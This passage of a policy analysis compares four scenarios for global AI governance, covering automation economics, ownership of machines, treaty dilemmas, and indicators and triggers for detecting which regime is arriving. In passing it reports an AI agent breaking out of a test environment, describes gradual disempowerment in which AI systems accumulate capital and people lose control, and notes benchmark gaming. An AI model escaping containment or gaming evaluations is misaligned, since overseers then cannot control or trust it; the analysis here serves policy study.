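| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | The same, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Depends on the slower automation that follows | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

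The 18% depends on assumed values. It is an assumed productivity of 0.5, minus a discount rate of 4% and depreciation of 10%, divided by 2. With a productivity of 0.3, the same formula gives 8%. The favorable result for workers in the first scenario is also sensitive to assumptions. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, accounts for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and workers lose their advantage after 25, even though machines never learn to do everything.

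Governments can reserve some jobs for people, such as the job of judge, and with enough of these jobs wages keep rising even when machines could do everything. They can also slow automation, which helps workers but reduces output by a growing fraction. Either policy would be easier to keep up if countries followed common rules. A country that reserved jobs on its own might lose business to a neighbour that did not.

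### Who owns the machines

Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that owns all the capital, so a collapse in wages need not make it poor. Most real households lack that protection. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) therefore adds ownership to the analysis. It cites US Gini coefficients (0 means everyone has the same, 1 means one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

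In their model, production needs physical capital, including chips and robots, and a person or AI software to direct it. Once software can direct everything, labour's share of income falls towards zero. The software's share also falls towards zero, because its owners can copy it until it runs on every available chip and robot. Hardware then becomes the bottleneck, and its owners receive nearly all the income, though software companies may make very large profits for a while first.

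If this is right, the capability axis used by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is a poor guide to who gets rich. Dozens of countries could build frontier models in data centres rented from a few owners, who would take most of the gains. Most of CFR's respondents expect concentrated gains and many also expect capability to spread, and the two beliefs are compatible. A tax on the use of AI models would help for some years and then raise almost nothing.

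Growiec and colleagues compare two more lasting remedies. A universal basic income, financed by taxes on capital, pays everyone the same amount. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share in the machines, and nobody may sell or accumulate these shares. Both could provide similar incomes, but under a basic income the original owners would keep the capital and have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Basic capital would therefore spread some power as well as money.

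Both remedies work better when countries coordinate, because owners can move capital abroad. The common rules on CFR's governance axis concern AI, so countries could agree on inspections while still competing for investors with low taxes. The right tax may also depend on how many firms there are. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers who build AI but could do something else instead. In that model, sharing the gains so that nobody loses requires taxing both profits and the workers who build AI, in proportions that change as AI becomes more productive.

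For a country behind the frontier, foreign ownership may matter more than anything on this list. Suppose foreigners own 60% of a country's machines. If 30% of output goes to machine owners, 18% of output goes abroad, and this rises to 48% if machine owners receive 80% of output.

### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control of the economy without a rebellion by machines. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to people, and people's loss of influence over one weakens their influence over the others. For example, a government funded by taxes from a few automated companies will respond more to those companies than to voters who have no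 wages to tax.

Growiec and colleagues include an economic version of this. Competitive pressure leads managers to let AI systems administer their companies' earnings, and the systems start to accumulate machines of their own. People keep their property and may become somewhat richer, but their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Economically, they are in the same position as if foreigners owned the machines. Inequality among humans may decline, because they are left with a stagnant economy in which wages still matter. A planner who relied on an inequality index would record this as an improvement.

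Critics object that societies would notice what is happening to them and resist. This is a good objection, but it assumes that resistance would still work. Another objection is that people can have power without working. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work, yet governments protect their pensions because pensioners vote. But a vote has force only if officials and soldiers carry out the result, and in this scenario machines have replaced many of them.

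Oil-producing countries offer some evidence, since their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. Many states that grew rich on oil before they had strong parliaments have remained autocracies. This suggests that people keep their influence more easily if the institutions come before the money. But even the autocracies needed human soldiers, so the comparison may be too optimistic for a fully automated state.

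Power could also concentrate quickly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a government project to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system strong enough to defeat a rival superpower would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. A race would require them to develop it fast and in secret, without public input. During that time, hardly anyone outside the project would know enough about it to enforce checks and balances.

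### The four worlds side by side

The table shows what each of CFR's worlds would mean if it lasted for decades. Entries marked D follow from CFR's definitions, those marked E rest mainly on evidence about today, and those marked A rest on argument, including economic models and historical analogies.

| | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |
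|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can build** | Two or three actors (D) | Dozens of actors (D) | Two or three actors (D) | Dozens of actors (D) |
| **Who can forbid** | Governments that host the leading labs, with difficulty (E) | Each government at home, and none abroad (E) | The leading powers together (A) | The major countries together (A) |
| **Who can appeal** | Citizens and firms of the leading countries (A) | Depends on the country (A) | Mainly the leading powers (A) | All members, if the rules create a tribunal (A) |
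| **Who can replace the rule-makers** | Voters in the leading democracies, if the labs obey the result (A) | Voters, country by country (A) | Nobody, unless the leading powers agree (A) | A broad coalition of members (A) |
| **Total income** | High, but rivalry absorbs much of it (A) | High, with much duplicated effort (A) | Lower if the rules slow automation (A) | High if shared standards help AI spread (A) |
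| **Distribution** | Very unequal (E) | More equal only if ownership of hardware spreads too (A) | The leading powers decide what others receive (A) | More equal between countries (A) |
| **Safety** | Danger from racing and war (A) | Danger from misuse (A) | Little misuse, if inspections work (A) | Depends on inspecting dozens of developers (A) |
| **Freedom** | A few governments and firms can watch everyone (A) | Varies, but people can change suppliers (A) | Each power may ignore repression by the other (A) | Wide choice, with a lot of monitoring (A) |
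| **Correcting mistakes** | Possible if a new rival appears (A) | Easy at home, hard worldwide (A) | Hard, because each power has a veto (A) | Slow, but members can learn from one another (A) |

Only three of the 36 entries rest mainly on evidence, and they extend today's conditions far into the future. The entries for the two worlds with coherent governance rest almost entirely on argument, because nobody has yet lived under common AI rules with real enforcement. A reader who prefers those worlds is therefore comparing an untested design with conditions that already exist.

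Domestic politics could also change many of the entries. Freedom in Regulated Bipolarity, for example, would improve greatly if elected parliaments oversaw both programmes.

### How common rules could entrench two powers

The rules of Regulated Bipolarity could keep the same two countries dominant, even though the regime looks safe. If a treaty allowed very large training runs only at licensed sites with approved security, the countries that already have such sites would get the first licences, train the inspectors and advise on newcomers' applications. This could exclude others even if those countries didn't intend it. CFR itself says that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave most of the world on the sidelines.

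The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how long such an arrangement can last. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and any of the five can block an amendment. They promised to negotiate about disarmament but still have nuclear weapons. Yet far fewer countries have acquired such weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s, and the treaty probably made the world safer by entrenching the five countries' privilege.

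Katzke and Futerman favour a verified agreement under which neither power builds superintelligence. Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, because victory would bring the danger of war, of losing control of the system and of losing democracy at home. In this illustration, a state ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

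| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If a state believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds 1/2, so inspections that raise each side's confidence can end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma the 4 and the 3 swap places, so racing is better however confident each side is that the other will hold back.

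Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumption of those who want to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If advantages come gradually, as they accept might happen with less extreme AI, the fear and the incentive to cooperate are both weaker. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful now that the same companies build frontier models, sell them to the public and supply them to armies.

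An agreement that binds the leading powers as tightly as everyone else would entrench them much less than one that licenses them to continue. The negotiators could also publish the conditions for new licences and require a new vote on them every few years. The duopoly is more an objection to a particular treaty than to having any treaty, since the same two countries might also dominate under Contested Hegemony, where nobody would inspect them.

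### How wide diffusion could raise misuse

Fragmented Multipolarity avoids a duopoly but gives more people the means to do serious harm. Grey and Segerie argue that a single motivated person with AI might manage what used to take a team of experts and considerable resources, such as designing a pathogen or attacking infrastructure.

The risk of catastrophe depends on the number of developers, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. If each of *n* developers has an independent probability *q* of enabling a catastrophe in any year, the probability of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*nT*</sup>. With *q* = 0.1% and *T* = 25 years, this probability is 7% for three developers and 71% for fifty. For fifty developers to be as safe as three, common rules would have to reduce each developer's annual probability by a factor of about 17. Inclusive Governance is therefore demanding,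 because it has the larger number of developers and needs very thorough inspection.

The calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because developers copy one another's safeguards and mistakes and so are not fully independent. Misuse also depends on how many people have access to a model, and three companies that publish their models' files could give more people access than fifty that keep them private. Wider access helps defenders too. A small hospital, for example, could use a capable model to find security flaws in its own software.

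The formula also omits a danger specific to concentration. With three developers, each one is more valuable to anyone who wants to seize power, and fewer others could resist. By Grey and Segerie's definition, the worst outcome of concentrated capability can be as severe as the worst outcome of diffusion. People who fear a pandemic more than a dictatorship will tend to prefer fewer developers, and the evidence is too thin to show whether they are right.

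### Three policies in four worlds

A government cannot choose its world, but it can choose a policy and ask how that policy would do in each. CFG recommends stress-testing policies in this way to find resilient ones. Suppose that a middle-sized country has three options. It can wait for a treaty, pass a fixed statute now, or pass a statute that parliament must review and vote on again every three years. The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 1 (bad) to 10 (good), with power and welfare combined:

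| Policy | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a treaty | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Fixed statute | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Statute with compulsory review | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.75 |

Waiting is excellent if a treaty comes, because the country can adopt it without first undoing laws of its own. If none comes, powerful companies operate for decades without rules. The fixed statute does best in Contested Hegemony, because a few strong companies would use any review to lobby for weaker rules. But it fails to cover the many small developers of Fragmented Multipolarity and fits badly with any later treaty. The reviewed statute has middling results in every scenario.

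On average, waiting wins narrowly. Another way to compare the policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's score in a world and the best score that any available policy achieves there. If *s*(*p*, *w*) is the score of policy *p* in world *w*, then

regret(*p*, *w*) = max<sub>*q*</sub> *s*(*q*, *w*) − *s*(*p*, *w*),

where *q* runs through all the policies. The best scores in the four worlds are 6, 5, 10 and 10, which gives these regrets:

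| Policy | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a treaty | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fixed statute | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Statute with compulsory review | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A government that wants to limit how badly it could have chosen would pass the statute with compulsory review.

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, extends this idea to far more than four worlds. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to address them, and repeat the test. They are looking for a policy that does acceptably well across most of the futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one. Analysts testing the review option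 might find that it fails mainly where companies supply most of the reviewers, and add a rule about who may serve.

The approach suits AI because probabilities are so hard to estimate. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. They recommend reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the capacity to adapt. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) similarly concludes that economic policy has to be adaptive, because Korinek and Suh's four scenarios differ so starkly.

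### Equal weights are a judgement too

The plain average gives each world a probability of 25%, which implies a 50% chance of coherent governance. Few of CFR's experts would agree with that. Weighting each fragmented world at 40% and each coherent one at 10% changes the averages to 3.6 for waiting, 4.6 for the fixed statute and 5.3 for the reviewed statute, which is now the best option on both counts.

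Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% of respondents put governance on the fragmented half of the scale, which is close to these weights. But that share measures how many respondents expect fragmentation, not how likely it is. If every respondent thought fragmentation 60% likely, all of them would be on the fragmented half, and the right weight would still be 60%.

The choice does not require an exact probability of fragmented governance. Let *f* be that probability, divided equally between the two fragmented worlds, with the remainder divided equally between the other two. Waiting then scores 10 − 8*f* on average and the reviewed statute scores 6.5 − 1.5*f*, so the statute is better when *f* exceeds 3.5/6.5, or about 54%.

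The fixed statute does better on average than the reviewed one only if Contested Hegemony alone has a probability of more than half. Below that threshold, waiting does better. A government therefore only has to decide whether fragmentation is clearly more likely than not.

Comparing worst regrets avoids the need for probabilities, but the least likely world can then determine the choice as easily as the most likely one. The choice also depends on which options are listed. Suppose somebody adds a total ban on advanced AI, which scores 10 in Contested Hegemony and 1 everywhere else. Its worst regret is 9, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best score in Contested Hegemony from 6 to 10. The reviewed statute's worst regret then rises from 4 to 5, and the reviewed statute loses its lead and ties with the fixed statute.

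The reviewed statute's lead was already small. If it scored 5 instead of 6 in Regulated Bipolarity, its worst regret would also be 5. Much therefore depends on whether the reviews would change anything. A parliament that renews the statute every three years without reading the evidence in effect has a fixed statute, and should score it as one.

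## Indicators that a regime is arriving or hardening

A government that has chosen a policy for an uncertain future still has to notice which scenario is unfolding. It needs indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely under one scenario than under another. It also needs triggers, which are indicator levels, fixed in advance, at which somebody reopens a decision or takes an action. For example, the owners of an old boiler might watch the gas bill and agree to call an engineer if it rises 20% above last winter's. Without an agreed figure, they would probably explain away each small increase.

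### Four tests of an indicator

A useful indicator takes different values in different scenarios. Total spending on AI could rise in all four of CFR's scenarios, so an increase wouldn't show which one is coming.

An indicator also has to appear while people can still act on it. In the invented country where a company runs the register of AI agents, doubled fees are a clear sign of entrenchment, but by then a replacement costs $900 million. Three years earlier, the ministry could have noticed that there was no rule on transferable records, although that is a weaker sign.

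An indicator must be something outsiders can observe. A regulator's willingness to confront a large company would be an excellent indicator if anyone could measure it. The number of investigations the regulator opens is a rough substitute.

An indicator should also be hard to game. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes how this happens to tests of AI. Meta, for example, tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style, submitted it to a public leaderboard, and released a substantially different version. Government statistics are equally vulnerable. A ministry that has to report how many reviews it completes can raise the number by making each review very short.

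Few indicators pass all four tests. Early signs tend to be weak, and the figures that are easiest to collect are often the easiest to manipulate.

### The arithmetic of a sign

Suppose that a health ministry has exempted AI note-taking tools from its safety rules. It thinks it equally likely that the governance gap is hardening and that the rules are catching up. Then it learns that parliament has renewed the exemption without a review. All figures in this example are invented. If a renewal of this kind has a probability of 0.8 when a gap is hardening and 0.4 when rules are catching up, the probability of hardening becomes

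(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%.

The same calculation gives these results for other observations:

| What the ministry observes | Probability if the gap is hardening | Probability if the rules are catching up | Probability of hardening afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A renewal without review | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| A serious incident | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Both, if independent | 0.48 | 0.20 | 71% |
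| No renewal without review | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |

The incident would dominate the news, but it changes the ministry's estimate by only five percentage points because incidents are almost as common when rules are catching up. The most informative observation in the table is that no renewal happens without a review, which few newspapers would report.

"Independent" here means that, within each scenario, one event doesn't make the other more likely. Two exemptions renewed without review would raise the probability to 80% if they were independent. If parliament renewed both in a single vote, the probability would stay at 67% because the second renewal would add no evidence.

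The answer also depends on whether the two probabilities are reasonable. If busy parliaments approve exemptions without examining them 70% of the time even when rules are catching up, a renewal raises the probability of hardening only to 53%. A ministry can check this by looking at how often parliaments did so in areas that later got proper rules.

Whether 67% is high enough to act on depends on what acting costs. Suppose that replacing the exemption would cost $12 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the gap is hardening, but none otherwise. Replacement is worthwhile if the probability of hardening exceeds 12/20, or 60%. The renewal alone would put the probability above that threshold, but the incident alone would not. If the odds of hardening were even, an inquiry that settled the question would be worth up to $4 million, because half the time it would lead to a replacement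 with a net gain of $8 million.

An event can affect future governance without being strong evidence of which regime is arriving now. Most of the experts Brandt and Segal surveyed expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent, but they were rating the accident as a cause of change. To use accidents as an indicator, a planner would have to know how much more common they are in one scenario than in another.

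### Signs of arrival and signs of hardening

Indicators of arrival show which regime is forming. They include the number of frontier developers, the progress of treaty talks and the spread of competing standards. Each needs a clear measure. A planner might count only developers whose best model is less than six months behind the leader's, since almost any country can claim to have a frontier model. For treaty talks, signed commitments are a better measure of progress than meetings. For standards, the planner could check whether a developer can use one test report in several markets or needs a new one for each.

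Signs of hardening show that a regime is becoming difficult to change, whichever regime it is. Most of them are in dull administrative records:

| Sign of hardening | What to count | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed exemptions | The share of renewals without a published review | The exemption works well and nobody objects |
| Lapsed reviews | Compulsory reviews more than six months late | The regulator is short of staff |
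| State dependence on a few suppliers | The months a ministry would need to switch to another supplier | One supplier is much better than the rest |
| Rising cost of amendment | The government's own estimate of switching costs, updated every year | More people use the system and benefit from it |
| Staff moving between regulators and firms | The share of senior officials who join a regulated firm within two years | The regulator needs people who understand the technology |

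Each sign has a harmless explanation, so a planner should look for several signs with different causes. Staff shortages could explain both late reviews and unexamined renewals, but not why a ministry needs three years to change suppliers. The difficulty of amending a rule also means little until the planner compares how fast it is growing with how fast the rule's harm is growing.

Signs that a regime is hardening can appear in a country long before anyone knows which of CFR's four scenarios is unfolding. For example, the hospital exemption could become permanent under any of them.

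### Indicators and triggers for the four worlds

The table below is for a middle-sized country that builds no frontier models. The levels are illustrative proposals, and the actions are all within such a country's power.

| World | Indicators | Proposed trigger | What the government reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contested Hegemony** | Developers within six months of the leader; the share of public AI spending that goes to the two largest suppliers; threats to withdraw services | Three or fewer such developers for a year, while two suppliers receive over 70% of public AI spending | Its contracts, to require transferable data and a second supplier |
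| **Fragmented Multipolarity** | The delay before an open model matches the best closed one; the number of major markets that reject one another's safety tests | A delay of under three months, while three major markets reject one another's tests | Its budget for defence against misuse, such as software repair and disease surveillance |
| **Regulated Bipolarity** | Mutual inspections by the US and China; licences limited to existing sites; refusals of applicants from other countries | A draft agreement on inspections that contains no procedure for new applicants | Its negotiating position, before the two powers issue the first licences |
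| **Inclusive Governance** | Major countries that accept a common inspectorate; inspected developers outside the US and China; contributions paid on time | A common inspectorate has examined ten developers in at least five countries | Its domestic statute, to accept the common test results |

Most triggers combine two conditions because one alone would fit several worlds. A small number of developers, for instance, is typical of both Contested Hegemony and Regulated Bipolarity. The trigger for Regulated Bipolarity uses a draft agreement rather than a signed one, because a country left outside a licensing system has little influence once the first licences are issued. It will therefore cause some false alarms, and a government that prepares for a treaty that is never signed will have wasted a few months of its diplomats' time.

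### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers tied to observable facts. For example, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

Sarma and colleagues also match the kind of evidence to the decision. Before a model is released, security measures should respond to what it can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can follow observed job losses and wages. But governments need years to set up retraining programmes and fund unemployment insurance, so they have to build these before the losses appear.

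One report proposes monitoring five areas: novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and capabilities that matter for national security. These would help a planner judge how fast AI is advancing and, to some extent, how many developers can keep up. None of the five covers who makes the rules or how easily anyone could change them, so a planner worried about entrenchment also has to monitor administrative records.

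Lists of indicators go out of date quickly. The report describes leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but elsewhere gives scores of about 85% and 70% for two models in February 2026. Sarma and colleagues say yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They would track several indicators in real time, much as traders do, and look for sudden jumps as well as trends.

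appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) is a working example of a continuous watch. It follows signals for a set of futures over 36 months, with AI-based tools collecting the news and human experts reviewing the assessments. The institute warns that the tools may miss or misinterpret developments. The outlook also shows how much upkeep the work needs: an edition last reviewed on 6 August 2026 can't take account of anything that happened that autumn.

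Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations and gained consumers quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means once a model has crossed it.

This fits awkwardly with the advice to set explicit triggers, but a government can reconcile the two by committing to reconsider a policy at a certain point without committing to the result. This compromise has a weakness when the danger is entrenchment, because a regulator that has grown close to an industry can hold the required meeting and decide to change nothing.

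### Finding questions that would change people's minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests a way of choosing indicators instead of collecting whatever is easy to count. A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome that people care about and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. In the report's example, a vaccinated person might be half as likely as average to catch an infection, and exposure might then make them 3.5 times as likely as before, so their overall risk would be 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 times the average.

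The study's distant outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability of the outcome, named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change their estimate, and said how much each would change it. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle later. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of the risk if it did or didn't happen.

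McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by value of information, meaning how much the answer would change a person's estimate on average. A simple version works for the hospital exemption. The ministry has a 60% chance of seeing an unreviewed renewal, which would raise its estimate by about 17 points, and a 40% chance of not seeing one, which would lower it by 25. The average change is 0.6 × 16.7 + 0.4 × 25 = 20 points, compared with 5 points for the serious incident.

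A dramatic but rare sign scores badly on this measure. Suppose the probability of someone leaking a memo in which officials promise a company never to review the exemption is 0.02 if the gap is hardening and 0.001 if it isn't. The leak would raise the ministry's estimate to 95%, but it is so unlikely that the average change in the estimate is less than one percentage point. A ministry with one analyst should have that analyst watch the renewals instead.

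The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that people will be able to settle by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. These are some of the scores:

| Question | Origin | Uncertainty about extinction the answer would resolve, on average |
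|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths without an effective response by 2050? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of parts of public life by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will a computer pass the Turing test in a long-running public bet? | Platform | 0.27% |
| Will there be restrictions on computing power? | Platform | 0.13% |

The question about public life shows how precise a good indicator can be, because an observer could check it without judging anyone's intentions. A country counts if, for example, AI systems keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year.

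But the question with the highest value of information is also one of the least useful as a warning, because many people would be dead by the time anyone could answer it. Value of information measures only how far an answer would move an estimate, so a planner has to weigh it against how early the answer would come.

The evidence for the method is thin. Eight people rated most of the questions, sometimes spending less than a minute on each. They predicted how they would change their minds, which may differ from how they actually will. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, so the questions reflect the views of a fairly worried group. Even the best question would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty unresolved.

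The approach could work well for regimes if the distant outcome were changed, for example to whether the same two countries will still decide in 2045 who may train the largest models. The answers might then rank in a very different order. The superforecasters found restrictions on computing power largely uninformative about extinction, but such restrictions could be quite informative about who controls licences. The interviewees should also differ, because procurement officers and administrative lawyers would probably know more than AI researchers about which contracts and procedures are hard to undo. McCaslin and colleagues suggest reducing the labour by writing only one or two questions per interview.

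### The readings in December 2026

Recent news on computing power, on autonomous weapons and on limits proposed by AI companies gives mixed signals about CFR's four worlds:

| Reading | Slightly favours | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The two worlds with concentrated capability | Contested Hegemony and Regulated Bipolarity |
| Frontier models trained with less computing power than expected | The two worlds with diffused capability | Fragmented Multipolarity and Inclusive Governance |
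| The UN decision on autonomous weapons | The two worlds with coherent governance, but barely | Regulated Bipolarity and Inclusive Governance |
| The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic | The two worlds with concentrated capability | Contested Hegemony and Regulated Bipolarity |

#### Computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. This total can't show which scenario is unfolding, because it would rise whether a few companies bought the chips or many did.

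The location of the chips is more informative. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If even China is so far behind, most countries are unlikely to build frontier models on their own hardware soon. But this comparison covers only two sites, and a country can spread its chips over many smaller ones.

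Sarma and colleagues rate computing power as one of the more robust signals of AI progress, but warn that it is necessary but not sufficient for capability. That warning became more pressing in early December, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and many far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. These models included some that advanced the frontier.

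As a rough illustration, a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, which dozens of governments and companies could afford. They would still need the researchers, the data and the many failed experiments behind a successful training run, none of which that figure includes. It is therefore only weak evidence for wider diffusion.

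The disclosure is a stronger sign of drift. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier model, and it counts later fine-tuning toward that total. The disclosure therefore doesn't prove that any particular model falls outside the law, but legislators should find out whether any do. The first frontier model to fall below the legal threshold would be a good trigger.

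#### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the decision as progress, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) presents it as a failure.

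The reports differ because they compare the decision with different alternatives. A planner can avoid this by listing the possible outcomes beforehand. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column starts from a 20% chance that the major powers will agree on coherent governance of AI:

| Outcome of the conference | Probability if coherent governance is coming | Probability if it isn't | Chance of coherent governance afterwards |
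|---|---|---|---|
| A mandate to negotiate a binding treaty | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Two years of drafting, with the legal status left open | 0.60 | 0.55 | 21% |
| No agreement | 0.10 | 0.40 | 6% |

The actual outcome is in the middle row and barely changes the estimate, because governments that disagree about rules can still agree to keep talking. It is better news than no agreement but worse news than a treaty mandate.

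The details are slightly more encouraging. CCW (2025), a report from the convention's meetings, records that in 2023 the states asked the experts only to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Drafting the instrument itself is a further step. However, Jurist reports that the convention's consensus rule let major military powers, including the United States and Russia, block a binding mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A broad coalition without the leading powers fits neither of CFR's coherent worlds well.

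The decision concerns weapons, so it does not affect how many developers can build frontier AI, but it could be an early sign of hardening. If the experts' mandate expires in 2028 and governments simply extend it, armies will have had two more years to buy autonomous weapons and build their tactics around them. Any extension without a decision on legal status would be a useful trigger.

#### Proposals to limit capability

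On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

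They suggested perplexity as the common measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely next words. If the average training loss is *L*, the perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, so perplexity falls as the loss falls. A limit would be a perplexity that companies agree not to go below.

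Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Perplexity does well on one of the four tests, because researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Outsiders can't observe perplexity unless a company publishes it. As Kaplan argues, it is also easy to game, because it ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stop the first stage just short of the limit and improve its model in the second.

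Even so, a flawed common measure may be better than computing power alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who argues this because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

The exchange suggests that capability is still concentrated, since two American companies can plausibly open a discussion about limits for the whole frontier. It doesn't show that governance is becoming coherent in CFR's sense, because no Chinese developer or government inspector is involved so far. Leading companies might propose limits because they fear losing control of AI or because a limit would stop newcomers from catching up, and the proposal would look much the same either way. Whether the companies accept an outside inspector would be a better indicator,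 because they would have to give something up to do so.

Actions that put a company at a disadvantage carry more weight than statements. Constantin reports that in September, according to OpenAI, an AI agent broke out of a test environment and the company temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models. OpenAI also showed competitors where it stands by publishing its perplexity. Both actions are better evidence of sincerity than the proposal, though the pause is self-reported.

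A planner shouldn't count OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply as two independent signs, because the proposal prompted the reply. The December readings are all mainly about a regime's arrival and contain little about signs of hardening, such as unreviewed exemptions, late reviews or departing officials. A government would have to search its own files for those.

### Late signals and missing data

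A trigger has to allow for the time people need to respond. In the invented example of the minister with a five-year horizon, reform stopped being worthwhile after about 4.1 years, when the cost of switching reached 50. Suppose that the government publishes each year's cost a year late and that parliament needs 18 months to pass a law. The law would then pass two and a half years after the cost reached the trigger, so the trigger has to be set at the cost after 1.6 years, which is 20 × 1.25<sup>1.6</sup>, or about 29, rather than at 50.

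An early trigger produces more false alarms, so the first response should require few resources. The ministry could begin an inquiry at 29 and draft a replacement only if the inquiry finds that the cost is rising faster than the harm.

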